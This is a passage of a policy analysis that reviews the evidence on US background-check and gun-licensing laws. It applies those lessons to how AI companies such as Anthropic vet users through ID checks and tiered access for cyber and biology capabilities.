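A high rating doesn't establish the size of an effect either. MacAllister and colleagues (2025) point out that the studies behind RAND's "supportive" rating for storage laws give very different estimates of the reduction in youth gun suicide, from about three-quarters to 10% or less. Some recent studies also found that storage laws were associated with a similar reduction in teenagers' non-gun suicides. Locking up guns shouldn't have that effect, so part of the apparent benefit may come from other differences between states. Even the top rating in the table is far from proof, and RAND itself warned in 2018 that "supportive" evidence on guns was not comparable to the evidence in more developed fields of social science.

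RAND noted in 2023 that policies with little evidence behind them might still be quite effective, so a weak rating doesn't show that a law fails. RAND's *Improving Gun Policy Science* blames the lack of evidence partly on the US government, which for three decades was reluctant to fund gun research at the level of other safety research.

### Too few states and too many laws at once

Researchers often can't distinguish a gun law's effect from ordinary variation, because there are only 50 states to study and many of them have relatively few gun homicides. Murphy and Morral (2026) warn in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that studies can therefore miss real effects, exaggerate them, or get their direction wrong.

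The exaggeration is the least obvious of these problems. Suppose a law cuts gun homicides by 5%, but the data are so noisy that only an estimated cut of 15% or more counts as significant. Most studies will find no significant effect, and any that finds a significant cut will make it look at least three times as big as it is. RAND's scale doesn't remove this problem, because it relies heavily on significant results. The 28–40% estimates for permits may be exaggerated for the same reason.

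States also tend to pass gun laws in bundles. Massachusetts made 23 changes to its gun laws in 1998, and a study that found fewer gun suicides afterwards couldn't determine which changes mattered. Some researchers count a state's gun laws instead of trying to separate their effects. Murphy and Morral cite one study in which an increase of about 27 laws was associated with a 24% lower rate of mass shootings. This is of little use to a legislature choosing one law, and the count may partly measure how willing a state is to regulate, which could affect violence in other ways. RAND's *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* (2024) uses 41 years of data to estimate the effects of six kinds of law, both individually and jointly.

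AI companies risk creating the same problem. Anthropic split its cyber access into three tiers in October 2026 and was offering a new model by November, so it would be hard to know whether the tiers or the model caused any change in misuse that autumn. But a company could introduce a new check for a randomly chosen half of its customers first and compare the two halves, which a legislature usually can't do.

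Two laws with the same label can also be quite different. Connecticut's seizure law covers anyone the authorities consider a threat to themselves or others. Indiana's also requires the person to be mentally ill or violently unstable. Grouping the two gives researchers more states to study, but the average effect may not describe either law well.

### Results that depend on the model

*The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) found serious statistical faults in earlier gun research. Some studies put so many variables into their models that they were partly fitting noise. Others overstated their precision. A study can do this by treating ten years of data from one state as ten independent pieces of evidence, even though a state with many homicides one year will probably have many the next. Degli Esposti and colleagues also cite a simulation study which found that common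 models in this field produce many false positives.

Researchers' choices can substantially change the estimated effect of a gun law, even when the overall conclusion holds. For Connecticut's permit law, one team studied 1984–2005 and found a 40% fall in gun homicides, while another studied 1985–2017 and found a 28% fall. Researchers disagree even about whether laws that make it easier to carry a concealed gun increase or decrease violent crime. One team linked these laws to a 13–15% increase after ten years, but critics who replicated the analysis found that decreases were more common than increases.

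RAND's main defence is to set its rules before looking at the results. *Racial and ethnic differences in the effects of state firearm laws*, which draws on the same continuing review, describes a search of 13 databases under a publicly registered protocol. The researchers decided in advance which studies to include, how to judge their quality and how to code their findings. This makes it harder to relax the standards for a study with a welcome result. Other reviews are often much worse. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* assessed six reviews that covered gun restrictions and rated five as critically low in quality.

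Fixed rules don't help much if the studies share a flaw. Two teams that run similar models on the same death records may agree because they made the same mistake. The requirement for two independent data sets partly guards against this, but it applies only to the "supportive" rating.

### Who paid for the review

Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy of Laura and John Arnold, funds RAND's gun project. Williams, in *Billionaire-funded 5th edition of RAND's gun policy report*, calls the Arnolds anti-gun and argues that their money left little doubt about what the researchers would find. But Williams also writes that RAND itself paid for the project before 2018, and the first edition, published in March 2018, already rated the evidence for storage laws as supportive. The Arnolds' money is therefore a poor explanation for that rating.

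Gun-rights groups also cite RAND's work when it supports their position. In February 2026, the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, cited the fifth edition to oppose a proposed ban in Virginia. NRA-ILA's *Virginia Legislature Moves Semi-Auto and Magazine Ban* (2026) correctly noted that RAND had rated the evidence inconclusive on whether bans on semi-automatic guns and large magazines reduce violent crime. A review written to please a funder who wanted stricter laws would probably not have given that rating.

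A better objection is about what researchers choose to study. NSSF (2020), the gun industry's trade association, complained that most gun research starts from its conclusion, and pointed to the lack of studies on defensive gun use. RAND can review only the studies that exist, and Napoletano lists defensive gun use, hunting and the gun industry among the major gaps that remain in 2026. The ratings are therefore a better guide to the deaths a law may prevent than to the burdens it places on lawful owners.

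## Background checks at the point of sale

In 1991 California both extended background checks to private gun sales and barred people with recent convictions for violent misdemeanours (lesser crimes such as simple assault or brandishing a gun) from buying handguns. Researchers found that the people California then turned away were less likely to be arrested for gun and violent crime than similar people who had bought guns earlier. Researchers found no significant change in gun deaths statewide.

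In other studies too, refusing a risky buyer seems to make that person somewhat less dangerous, but extending checks to private sales often leaves a state's crime rate about the same. An AI company could run into the same problem when it tries to find out whether its own checks work.

### What refused buyers did next

A study of background checks has to compare refused buyers with people who have similar criminal records but got their guns anyway. A comparison with ordinary gun owners would be useless, because people with criminal records get into more trouble whether or not they own a gun.

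*Effectiveness of denial of handgun purchase* (Wright, Wintemute and Rivara, 1999) compared two groups who tried to buy handguns in California in 1977. The state refused the first group because they had felony convictions, and approved the second, who had felony arrests but no convictions. Over the next three years, the approved group's risk of a new gun offence was 21% higher than the refused group's (95% confidence interval 8–36%), and their risk of a violent offence was 24% higher (11–39%). The refused group was probably more dangerous to begin with, in which case the study understates the benefit of refusing them.

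The 1991 law allowed a closer match, because convictions that hadn't stopped anyone from buying a handgun in 1990 did so a year later. Wintemute, Wright and colleagues (2001), in *Subsequent criminal activity among violent misdemeanants who seek to purchase handguns*, compared 986 people whom California refused in 1991 with 787 people who had bought handguns in 1989 or 1990 despite having the same kinds of conviction. Everyone was between 21 and 34. The researchers' longer report, *Effectiveness of Denial of Handgun Purchase by Violent Misdemeanants* (2002), gives the share of each group that police arrested within three years:

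| | Refused in 1991 | Bought in 1989–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested for a gun or violent crime | 20.1% | 23.9% |
| Arrested for any other crime | 22.8% | 21.3% |

After adjusting for age, sex and criminal history, the buyers' risk of arrest for a gun or violent crime was 29% higher (interval 4–60%) than that of people who were refused, so refusal cut the risk by about 22%. There was no real difference for other crimes, which makes the result more believable, since not having a gun shouldn't stop anyone from shoplifting or driving drunk.

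The absolute benefit is modest. Police arrested about four fewer people for gun or violent crimes for every 100 whom California refused, so it took roughly 26 refusals to avoid one such arrest. Police still arrested a fifth of the refused group for these crimes.

P. H. Blackman objected that the two groups lived through different crime trends. Violent crime in California rose about 9% in the three years after the purchases and fell 7% in the three years after the refusals. Wintemute and colleagues replied, reasonably it seems, that this comparison was misleading because the state's violent crime rate was higher in the refused group's first and second years of follow-up than in the buyers'.

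A bigger worry is that the result is fragile. When the researchers counted repeat arrests as well as first ones, the buyers' extra risk shrank from 29% to 12%, and the confidence interval included zero. They also warned that an unmeasured difference between the groups could produce an effect of this size. Both studies come from one state and an overlapping team of researchers. They are reasonable evidence that refusing sales does some good, but weak evidence for the exact percentage.

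### What happened to state crime rates

California's 1991 reform apparently reduced arrests among the people it blocked, but a study by Castillo-Carniglia and others found no significant change in the state's gun homicides or suicides through 2000. The study, described by Degli Esposti and colleagues, compared California with a synthetic control drawn from 32 other states.

Indiana and Tennessee provide a test in the opposite direction, because they stopped requiring checks on private handgun sales in 1998. If those checks had been saving lives, deaths should have risen. *Repeal of Comprehensive Background Check Policies and Firearm Homicide and Suicide* (Kagawa, Castillo-Carniglia and colleagues, 2018) compared each state with a synthetic control and found differences within the range of natural variation. But that range was wide enough to include Indiana's difference of 0.7 gun homicides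 per 100,000 people, which would be 42 deaths a year in a state of six million. The study therefore can't show that the repeal was harmless.

The laws of the 1990s may have failed because criminal records were patchy. *Effects of comprehensive background-check policies on firearm fatalities in 4 states* (Kagawa, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2023) examined laws from 2013 to 2015, when records were better. Gun homicide rates in Colorado, Oregon and Washington differed from those of their synthetic controls by only 0.09 to 0.18 per 100,000, which again could easily be chance. Oregon had 0.80 fewer gun suicides per 100,000 than its synthetic control, but that result depended on the choice of model. The researchers couldn't build a good synthetic control for Delaware.

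Murders are rare, which makes any effect on them hard to detect, so Charbonneau and colleagues studied gun robberies and gun assaults in the same four states plus Vermont. They used an augmented version of the synthetic control method, which uses a regression to estimate and correct for the distortion that arises when the mix of comparison states is an imperfect match.

These are the average changes across the five states, through 2020:

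| Crime | Change per 100,000 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gun robberies | +0.5 | −9.7 to +8.4 |
| Gun assaults | +0.4 | −8.7 to +10.9 |
| Robberies without a gun | −0.9 | −5.3 to +3.3 |
| Knife assaults | −1.6 | −14.7 to +12.9 |

The last two rows are crimes that the law shouldn't affect.

The estimated effects on gun crime are close to zero, but the intervals are very wide. The study's figures imply an average of about 30 gun robberies per 100,000 people, so the interval for gun robberies runs from a fall of about a third to a rise of more than a quarter. The interval for gun assaults runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a quarter. These results are consistent both with a law that had no effect and with one that prevented one in ten gun robberies.

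Gun robberies and assaults are more common than murders, but they also vary more from year to year, which cancelled much of the advantage of having more cases. The data are also poor, because police forces report these crimes voluntarily. For one state, more than 60% of the data on gun assaults were missing.

The researchers also ran an ordinary regression, which did show a significant fall in gun robberies in Vermont. But it showed a similar fall in robberies without guns, so the law probably wasn't the cause.

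*State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimated the effects of six kinds of law together and also found little evidence that background checks reduce gun homicides. Its central estimate was that the checks increased gun homicides by 7%, with a range from a 7% decrease to a 23% increase. It estimated a 17% probability that they had reduced gun homicides.

### The studies that found fewer homicides

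Charbonneau and colleagues list four panel studies (which follow many states over many years) that linked comprehensive background checks to lower homicide rates. One found the link only for African Americans, while another found no difference between Black and white residents. Two further studies found no benefit. RAND rates the evidence that private-sale checks reduce homicides as moderate, so the favourable results should not be dismissed.

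Permit laws may account for some of the benefit that earlier studies attributed to universal background checks. Michael Siegel, a public health researcher, worked on three of the four favourable studies. At least one of those three counted a state as having universal checks if it required either a point-of-sale check or a permit. It linked such laws to homicide rates about 15% lower, a substantial difference. It found no significant link with non-gun homicides, as we would expect if the laws worked by limiting access to guns. Siegel later separated the two kinds of law in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates* (2024) and found that only permit laws were associated with lower gun homicide rates.

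### Why both findings can be true

Ludwig and Cook evaluated the Brady Act in 2000 by comparing 32 states that had no similar law before it with 18 that did. Overall homicide and suicide rates barely differed, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Can universal background checks curb gun violence?*, though gun suicide fell among people aged 55 and over. The simplest explanation for the small overall difference is that background checks stop very few people.

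Wintemute and colleagues argued that this result was almost inevitable, because so few people were refused guns in those years that a 20–25% cut in their risk couldn't have shown up in a state's homicide rate. They compared the evaluation to judging a vaccine by the health of a whole population when only a few people have been vaccinated. They are right that the test was not sensitive enough, but a law that affects too few people to show up in the death rate also can't be preventing a large share of deaths.

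Charbonneau and colleagues set out what has to happen before a check can stop a dangerous person from getting a gun. The law has to disqualify that person, the record has to be available, someone has to run the check, and the buyer must not get a gun some other way. If any one of these fails, the check fails. The share of dangerous buyers whom the system stops is therefore a product:

**share stopped = share disqualified × share whose record turns up × share who face a check × share with no other route**

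Each share applies only to the people left over from the step before. Here is an example that starts with 1,000 people who would use a gun to hurt someone and don't yet have one:

| Condition | Share | Source of the number | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law disqualifies them | 40% | Illustrative | 400 |
| The check would find the record | 80% | Measured: rough share of California criminal cases with an outcome on file around 1990 | 320 |
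| They face a check | 78% | Measured: gun owners in a 2019 survey who got their latest gun with a check | 250 |
| They find no other gun | 30% | Illustrative | 75 |

The system stops 75 of the 1,000, or 7.5%, even though two of its four parts work about 80% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because both measured numbers describe people in general, and someone planning a robbery is presumably more likely than the average gun owner to avoid a check.

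Nobody has a good estimate of the last share, but the calculation doesn't need one, because the 22% reduction in arrests in the Californian studies already accounts for refused buyers who got a gun elsewhere. Of the 1,000 people in the example, 250 would be refused. If refusal cuts their violence by 22%, violence by the whole group falls by about 5.5%.

Computer models produce similar results. In *Simulating the bounds of plausibility*, disqualifying high-risk people cut gun homicides by 5–10% even with imperfect enforcement, but a cut of 20% or more needed almost perfect enforcement. *Would restricting firearm purchases due to alcohol- and drug-related misdemeanor offenses* found that new disqualifications could have a sizeable effect among the people they covered but only a small one on the whole population. These simulations show that the two findings are compatible, but they don't establish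 that the estimates are accurate.

The benefit of *extending* checks to private sales is smaller still, because licensed dealers already had to run them. Suppose the extension raises the share of dangerous buyers who face a check from 65% to 78%. With the other shares unchanged, the number stopped would rise from 62 to 75 out of 1,000. The extension should also leave more of the buyers whom dealers turn away with no other route to a gun, because private sellers are their obvious alternative. If that share also rose from 25% to 30%, the number stopped would go from 52 to 75. Either way, the law would stop an extra 1–2% of dangerous buyers, and a study with intervals as wide as Charbonneau's would almost certainly not detect a difference that small.

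In some states, the law may not have changed how many people faced a check. Studies that Degli Esposti and colleagues reviewed found that background checks increased after the new laws in Delaware and Oregon, but not clearly in Colorado or Washington. If private sellers in Washington mostly kept selling without checks, there is no reason to expect the law to reduce robberies there.

There is also some evidence that buyers get around the check by going elsewhere. In a 1991 survey of state prisoners, half of those who had bought their latest handgun from an illegal source said they had avoided shops because they were worried about a background check. The check changed where they bought a gun but didn't stop them from getting one. The survey didn't cover people who gave up on buying a gun because of the check, so it doesn't measure how often that happened.

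### Checking a passport and a face

AI companies also check users' identities outside the access tiers. According to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*, Anthropic asks some Claude users for a physical government-issued ID when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine safety checks. Another company, Persona, verifies the ID. Users can try again if their photo is blurry or their document has expired.

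The technology news site Techzine reports that Anthropic's privacy policy from July 2026 allows it to keep a scan of the ID, a photo or video of the user, and "facial geometry templates", which are measurements of a face that software can compare with the picture on the document. A live selfie makes it harder to use a stolen passport, since the thief also has to look like its owner. A gun dealer makes a somewhat similar check by comparing the customer with the photo on a driving licence.

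The four conditions show what the document and selfie can and can't do.

Identity verification does very little to show whether a person is disqualified. Someone who wants to attack hospitals, and has a valid passport and no history with the company, will pass. The check is useful when the rule concerns something printed on the document, such as age or nationality. When the US government blocked foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no quick way to tell who was foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Techzine suggested the new ID check might be a way to bring them back.

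The most useful record for an AI company to check a customer against is its own list of people it has banned. Verifying identity makes a ban harder to evade, but the check catches only people who have already committed an offence that the company noticed.

An AI company is better placed than a state government to ensure that checks take place. Two people can trade a gun without telling anyone, but every request to a model on Anthropic's servers goes through Anthropic, so it could in principle check everyone. In practice, the July policy covered the consumer plans (Free, Pro and Max) but not Team, Enterprise or the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. An attacker with a business account might therefore never be asked for a selfie, although the access tiers have checks of their own.

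Better selfie checks don't stop people from getting access elsewhere. Forrester expects some users to respond to ID checks by switching to companies that don't require them, or by running models themselves. Many of those users will just dislike handing over a passport, but attackers can use the same routes. These alternatives are probably more useful for cyberattacks than for dangerous biology, so the same ID check could be more effective in biology.

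Suppose that 5% of the people who would misuse a model are on a ban or sanctions list, the check recognises 90% of those, everyone has to take it, and half of those refused have no good alternative. All four numbers are invented. The check would then stop about 2.3% of would-be attackers. A much better face-matching system that recognises 99% would raise this to only about 2.5%, because almost everyone the check misses has a clean record, and face matching can't flag someone who isn't on a list.

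Under the access tiers, by contrast, a customer is ineligible until the company approves them. The first share then becomes the share of attackers who can't produce the evidence the company asks for. If that were 50% instead of 5%, and the other numbers stayed the same, the system would stop about 23% of attackers. A company should therefore probably spend on vetting before it buys a more sophisticated selfie check, as long as honest applicants can supply the evidence.

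The firearm studies also suggest how a company could test this. Wintemute and colleagues compared people refused just after a rule change with similar people approved just before it. An AI company could make the same comparison whenever it tightens the requirements for an access tier, and it would learn more than by waiting for the worldwide number of cyberattacks to fall. However, it would have trouble tracking the people it refuses. California's arrest records covered both groups, whereas a company can monitor approved customers on its own servers but usually doesn't know what refused applicants do with someone else's model.

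## Licences required before purchase

Connecticut began requiring a permit to buy a handgun in 1995, and Missouri stopped requiring one in 2007. Researchers estimate that gun homicides were then lower in Connecticut and higher in Missouri than they would otherwise have been. A few studies have also used the same method to evaluate both permits and point-of-sale checks, and permits did better in each.

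### Permits and checks in one model

Siegel followed 48 states from 1976 to 2022, leaving out New Hampshire and Vermont because too much of their data was missing. His difference-in-differences model estimated the effects of both kinds of law together and adjusted for such things as poverty, alcohol consumption and three other gun laws. These are the estimated changes, with 95% intervals:

| Law | Gun homicides | Homicides without a gun | All homicides |
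|---|---|---|---|
| Permit required for every gun | −18.3% (−32.0 to −1.9) | −4.5% (−14.4 to +6.6) | −15.4% (−28.5 to −0.01) |
| Universal checks, no permit | +3.7% (−5.3 to +13.6) | +2.9% (−2.6 to +8.8) | +1.3% (−6.9 to +10.4) |

States in the study averaged 4.3 gun homicides per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, an 18.3% cut would mean about 47 fewer deaths a year in a state of six million. But the interval ranges from almost no benefit to a cut of nearly a third, and it slightly overlaps the interval for checks alone.

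Siegel counted a permit law only if it covered every kind of gun, so he classed Maryland, which requires a licence only for handguns, as a state with checks and no permit. This makes the comparison less clear, because some of the states classed as having no permit required a handgun licence, which may have had much the same effect.

A bigger problem is that states where gun violence is low or falling may be the ones that pass permit laws. Siegel says he therefore can't conclude that permits caused the reduction. His method doesn't fully guard against this problem, because in about half of the adopting states, gun homicide rates had been changing at a moderately different pace from rates elsewhere just before the law.

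Crifasi and others made a similar comparison for large urban counties from 1984 to 2015. They later found they had miscoded some state laws. The corrected results, in *Correction to: Journal of Urban Health* (2018), link permits to 11% fewer gun homicides (interval 7–15%) and checks alone to 10% more (8–13%).

The same model also linked laws that bar violent misdemeanants from having guns to 24% *more* gun homicides. That is hard to believe, given that California's refusals under such a law seem to have reduced arrests among the people refused. States may pass these laws when violence is already rising, or those states may have other problems that the model misses. Such errors could also distort the permit estimate. The misdemeanour estimate was also fragile, since correcting a handful of entries moved it from 14% to 24%.

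### Missouri's repeal

Missouri had required handgun buyers to get a licence from the local sheriff's office since 1921, whether they bought from a dealer or a private seller. The repeal in August 2007 ended both the licence and the only required check on private sales. Dealers still had to run the federal check.

*Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History* (Hasegawa, Webster and Small, 2019) compares Missouri with the eight states on its border. The recession that began around the time of the repeal might have affected violent states differently from peaceful ones, so the paper splits the neighbours into those that had more gun homicides than Missouri in the 1990s and those that had fewer, and compares Missouri with each group. If the recession's effect grew or shrank steadily with a state's level of violence, the effect of the repeal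 should lie between the two estimates.

These are gun homicides per 100,000 people:

| | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change | Extra rise in Missouri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 | |
| More violent neighbours (Arkansas, Illinois, Tennessee) | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 | 1.3 |
| Less violent neighbours (Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska, Oklahoma) | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 | 0.9 |

The two estimates correspond to increases of 27% and 17%, and the interval that allows for chance runs from 11% to 35%.

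Other events in Missouri may also have affected gun homicides. Serious unrest in Ferguson in 2014 may have made policing less effective, but gun homicides had already risen more in Missouri than in either comparison group by 2013. Missouri also adopted, at the same time as the repeal, a Stand Your Ground law, which widens the right to use force in self-defence. Sixteen other states adopted such laws within a few years. When Hasegawa and his co-authors repeated the calculation for those states, only Oklahoma showed a bigger rise than Missouri, and only in the comparison with less violent neighbours.

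The largest estimate for Missouri comes from McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues, in *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide*. Using a synthetic control and data up to 2017, they estimated that gun homicides rose by 47% after the repeal. But homicides without a gun also rose, by 18%, which the repeal shouldn't have caused. If whatever caused that increase raised gun homicides by the same proportion, the repeal would account for a rise of about 25%, which is within the range that Hasegawa and colleagues found. This adjustment is rough, but it suggests that 47% is too high.

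### Connecticut's estimate shrinks

The first synthetic control study of Connecticut's gun law estimated a 40% fall in gun homicides over ten years. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, quickly checked this figure before reading the full paper. Guns account for about two-thirds of murders in Connecticut, so a 40% fall in gun homicides should have cut all murders by roughly a quarter, unless killers switched weapons. He saw no obvious drop of that size when he compared Connecticut's murder rate with the national one.

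He also objected to the comparison state. According to Reason, a libertarian magazine, the synthetic Connecticut was 72% Rhode Island. Rhode Island had an unusual spike in murders just after Connecticut's law took effect, so that spike could explain much of the gap between the real and the synthetic Connecticut. Rhode Island has only about a million people, so a few dozen extra murders can change its rate a great deal.

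Other methods give smaller estimates. The original researchers also ran an ordinary difference-in-differences analysis, which Degli Esposti and colleagues report showed a smaller fall. McCourt and his co-authors followed Connecticut until 2017 and estimated a 28% fall. Their figure may be lower partly because a brief spike matters less over two decades. But the longer study also covers more years after 1999, when Connecticut began letting police seize guns from dangerous people, and some of the fall may be due to that law.

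Besides introducing a permit, the original law raised the minimum age for buying a handgun from 18 to 21 and required safety training, according to HuffPost's *Connecticut Gun Control Law Sharply Reduced Gun-Related Violence, Report Says*.

### Maryland tried both

Maryland is the closest thing to a direct test, because it extended background checks to private handgun sales in 1996 and then added a licence in 2013. McCourt and colleagues found no consistent change in deaths after the 1996 law or a similar one in Pennsylvania. *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) estimates that hospital admissions for gun injuries fell by 32% after the 2013 law.

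That contrast is encouraging, but the second result covers only three years, and Maryland's admissions had already been drifting down relative to its synthetic control. The evidence on deaths is less clear. *Examining the impacts of firearm purchaser licensing laws on firearm deaths* (Kennedy, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found consistent reductions among people aged 15 to 24 after Connecticut's law but mixed results in Maryland.

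Michigan partly repealed its licence requirement in 2012, ending it for purchases from dealers but keeping it for private sales. Doucette and colleagues found no clear change in hospital admissions. A licence may add little when a dealer already runs a background check, and have most of its effect in private sales. But their standard error implies a range from roughly a 27% fall to a 15% rise, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

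Permits probably reduce gun homicides, but a cut of 10–25% fits the evidence better than the 28–47% estimated for the two best-known states. RAND has become more confident in that evidence but still rates it as limited. Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University co-authored nearly all these studies, apart from Siegel's, which is one reason for caution. It would help if an unconnected team re-examined Missouri and Maryland.

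### Which part of a licence matters

Licensing laws differ a lot from state to state. *Firearm Purchaser Licensing*, a 2025 Johns Hopkins report by Villarreal, Barnhorst and colleagues, recommends five features: safety training, fingerprinting, applying in person, a comprehensive background check and a waiting period. It counts eleven states with active licensing laws, of which only Delaware, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Oregon have all five features. Connecticut isn't one of those five states, so a licensing law may bring a large benefit without having every recommended feature.

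No study isolates which feature matters. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and some fit the evidence better than others.

Siegel suggests that dealing with the police may make a difference. Someone wanted for a crime might not want to walk into a police station, and an officer may notice something a database wouldn't show, such as that the applicant is drunk. Connecticut's law required people to apply to the police in person, and in Missouri the sheriff issued the licences. Both laws fit this explanation, but they also had other features. Testing it would require comparing these permits with ones that people can get online or by post.

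Fingerprints tie an applicant to their own criminal record even if they use a false name or someone else's licence. Maryland introduced fingerprinting with its 2013 law. But according to the Abell Foundation (2022), applicants there must also complete a safety course, so the fall in hospital admissions can't be credited to fingerprints alone. Fingerprinting also doesn't screen out buyers who have no criminal record.

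Siegel also suggests that permits work better because they involve a search of state records, which are more likely than federal records to show restraining orders and less serious crimes. This is plausible, but in some states a state agency already runs some or all of the point-of-sale check. If fuller records were the whole explanation, checks in those states should work about as well as permits, but Siegel didn't test this.

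Delay could also matter, because someone who is suicidal or furious may calm down while the application is pending. This would help explain why McCourt and his co-authors found fewer gun suicides after Connecticut's law and more after Missouri's repeal. However, the delay mostly affects people who don't yet have a licence. A Maryland licence lasts ten years, and its holder can buy another handgun without repeating the licensing process.

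Renewal is easier to rule out as a cause of the fall in hospital admissions that Doucette and his co-authors attributed to Maryland's 2013 law. The first licences under the law weren't due for renewal until 2023, and the hospital data end in 2016. Renewal may still be useful later on.

The last explanation is that licences deter straw buyers. A person with a clean record can pass a dealer's check in minutes. In Maryland they must first give fingerprints, take a course and pay about $100, which is a lot of trouble to go to for a friend who wants a gun. Doucette's team cite a survey in which 40% of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market said guns had become harder to find after the 2013 law. This partly supports the idea, although most respondents didn't report more difficulty.

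Permits do better than point-of-sale checks that search many of the same records. The most promising explanations seem to be that permits deter straw buyers and make people face an official. But that is a judgement about plausibility, so an AI company that copied only those two features couldn't assume it would get the benefit of a permit law.

### The Christchurch attacker's licence

Strict licensing rules can still fail if the people applying them are careless. In March 2019 an Australian living in New Zealand murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. He had held a firearms licence since late 2017, which allowed him to buy guns legally.

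New Zealand's process was more thorough than a US background check. Police interviewed the applicant and two referees, one of whom was supposed to be a close relative. The applicant's family was in Australia, so police accepted a friend he knew mainly through online gaming. The other referee was the friend's parent. A Royal Commission of Inquiry reported in 2020 that police had not met the required standards in running the licensing system and had not properly considered whether the friend was a suitable substitute for a relative.

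Police were meant to interview a relative so that they would hear from someone who knew the applicant well. A gaming friend couldn't give them that, even if he answered every question honestly, so the interviews were a much weaker safeguard than they appeared. It's unclear whether better vetting would have stopped the attack, since the man had no serious criminal record and a relative might have vouched for him too.

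### What AI programmes ask for beyond identity

AI companies also have to decide how much evidence is enough. For its lowest cyber tier, Anthropic verifies the applicant's identity and asks for a description of their security work. For Red Team Access, which allows help with attack tools and exploits, it also wants proof that the applicant already does this kind of work:

| Applicant | Evidence |
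|---|---|
| A company's own red team | Proof of a security programme, such as an independent certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for a year; details of the team; confirmation that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance; **and** certified staff, published work or a redacted test report |
| An established testing firm | **One** of: a testing accreditation, a recent credit for finding a vulnerability, the right to assign official vulnerability numbers, or full membership of an international association of security teams |
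| A smaller testing firm | Business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, **and** a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year |

Government red teams face similar requirements to companies' own teams, without having to prove that they have a security programme.

Some of this evidence is hard to fake. Anthropic prefers sources it can check, such as a public registry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence has to match the applicant's. These rules address part of what went wrong in New Zealand, where the police relied on referees the applicant had chosen. A client reference has the same weakness, though, because the applicant picks the client.

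A testing firm's easiest route to approval may be a single credit for finding a vulnerability, which Anthropic can quickly confirm in a public catalogue of software flaws. The credit shows that the firm can find flaws and has reported at least one, but not that it reports every flaw it finds. A skilled criminal group could set up a company and earn a credit. Anthropic does say that the listed evidence doesn't guarantee approval.

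Most of the evidence applicants must provide shows competence rather than trustworthiness. Requiring it should still keep out many dangerous applicants, because people with few skills probably gain the most from a model that writes exploits for them and would struggle to produce an accreditation or a test report. Expert attackers are more likely to get through. They need the model less for any one attack, but it could still help them attack many more targets.

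Confirming that a test is authorised is a more relevant check, since the same exploit is legal or criminal depending on whether the system's owner agreed to it. An ordinary gun licence has no equivalent, because nobody approves each later use of the gun. A dishonest in-house team could still lie about having permission. A security firm that wants to use its access for clients needs a separate approval. If it runs a managed service, its clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and can't query the model themselves.

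OpenAI puts more weight on purpose, and in biology it looks at whether the research fits the institution's mission. An applicant can easily invent a purpose, but it is harder to invent one that fits the institution's existing work. For example, a cancer centre's request for help making a respiratory virus spread more easily would raise suspicion. This check is probably more useful in biology than in cybersecurity, where a legitimate tester's work can involve attacking almost any kind of system.

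Compared with a gun licence, the AI programmes ask for more evidence of competence and purpose but leave out several of the features that might make permits work:

| Gun licence | Closest equivalent for AI access |
|---|---|
| A government agency decides | The company decides, though the US government helps to review Anthropic's highest cyber tier |
| The applicant may have to appear in person | Anthropic may ask an individual for a live selfie |
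| Fingerprints, in some states | Photo ID or business registration, neither of which leads to a criminal record |
| A search of criminal records | For Anthropic's top two cyber tiers, the customer attests that it runs background checks |
| Safety training, in some states | Professional certifications and accreditations |
| A wait while the agency decides | A target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access |
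| The licence belongs to one person | An organisation usually gets the approval and chooses who uses it |

The last difference may be the most important, because part of a gun licence's value could come from making the buyer deal with an official under their own name. A penetration tester whose employer has Red Team Access may never deal with Anthropic. The organisation bears the burden of applying, which could deter someone from inventing a company but won't deter an employee of a real one.

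The wait for a licence is also less likely to prevent misuse of AI. It gives an impulsive gun buyer time to reconsider, but someone preparing a cyberattack or growing a virus is probably planning over weeks or months.

A randomised trial could help show which features matter for AI access. Anthropic could, for example, require a live interview for a random half of the organisations applying for Red Team Access, then compare how many in each half abandon their applications and how many later lose access for misuse. Misuse by approved customers may be too rare to show a difference quickly. Anthropic would know the number of abandoned applications within months, and could follow up with some of the applicants who dropped out to see whether the interview had put off impostors or only legitimate security teams that were too busy.

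## Disqualifying criteria and missing records

A background check can stop a dangerous buyer only if the law disqualifies that person and someone has filed the record. These are the first two conditions in the chain that Charbonneau and colleagues describe. Legislatures choose the criteria, and badly chosen criteria let dangerous people through even when every record is complete. The records come from many courts, police forces and government agencies, and any of them can fail to send one.

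### How well past crimes predict violence

Federal law doesn't bar most people convicted only of misdemeanours other than domestic violence, or people arrested but never convicted, from buying guns. Researchers in California have followed buyers like these for years after they passed the background check, to see how many committed violent crimes.

In *Prior misdemeanor convictions as a risk factor* (1998), Garen Wintemute and others studied 5,923 people under 50 who legally bought handguns in California in 1977. Over the next 15 years, buyers with at least one misdemeanour conviction were 7.5 times as likely to face a new criminal charge as buyers with no record. Men with two or more convictions for violent misdemeanours were 15 times as likely to face a charge of murder, rape, robbery or aggravated assault. Buyers with only one conviction, for an offence that involved neither violence nor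 a gun, were nearly five times as likely to face a later violent or gun-related charge.

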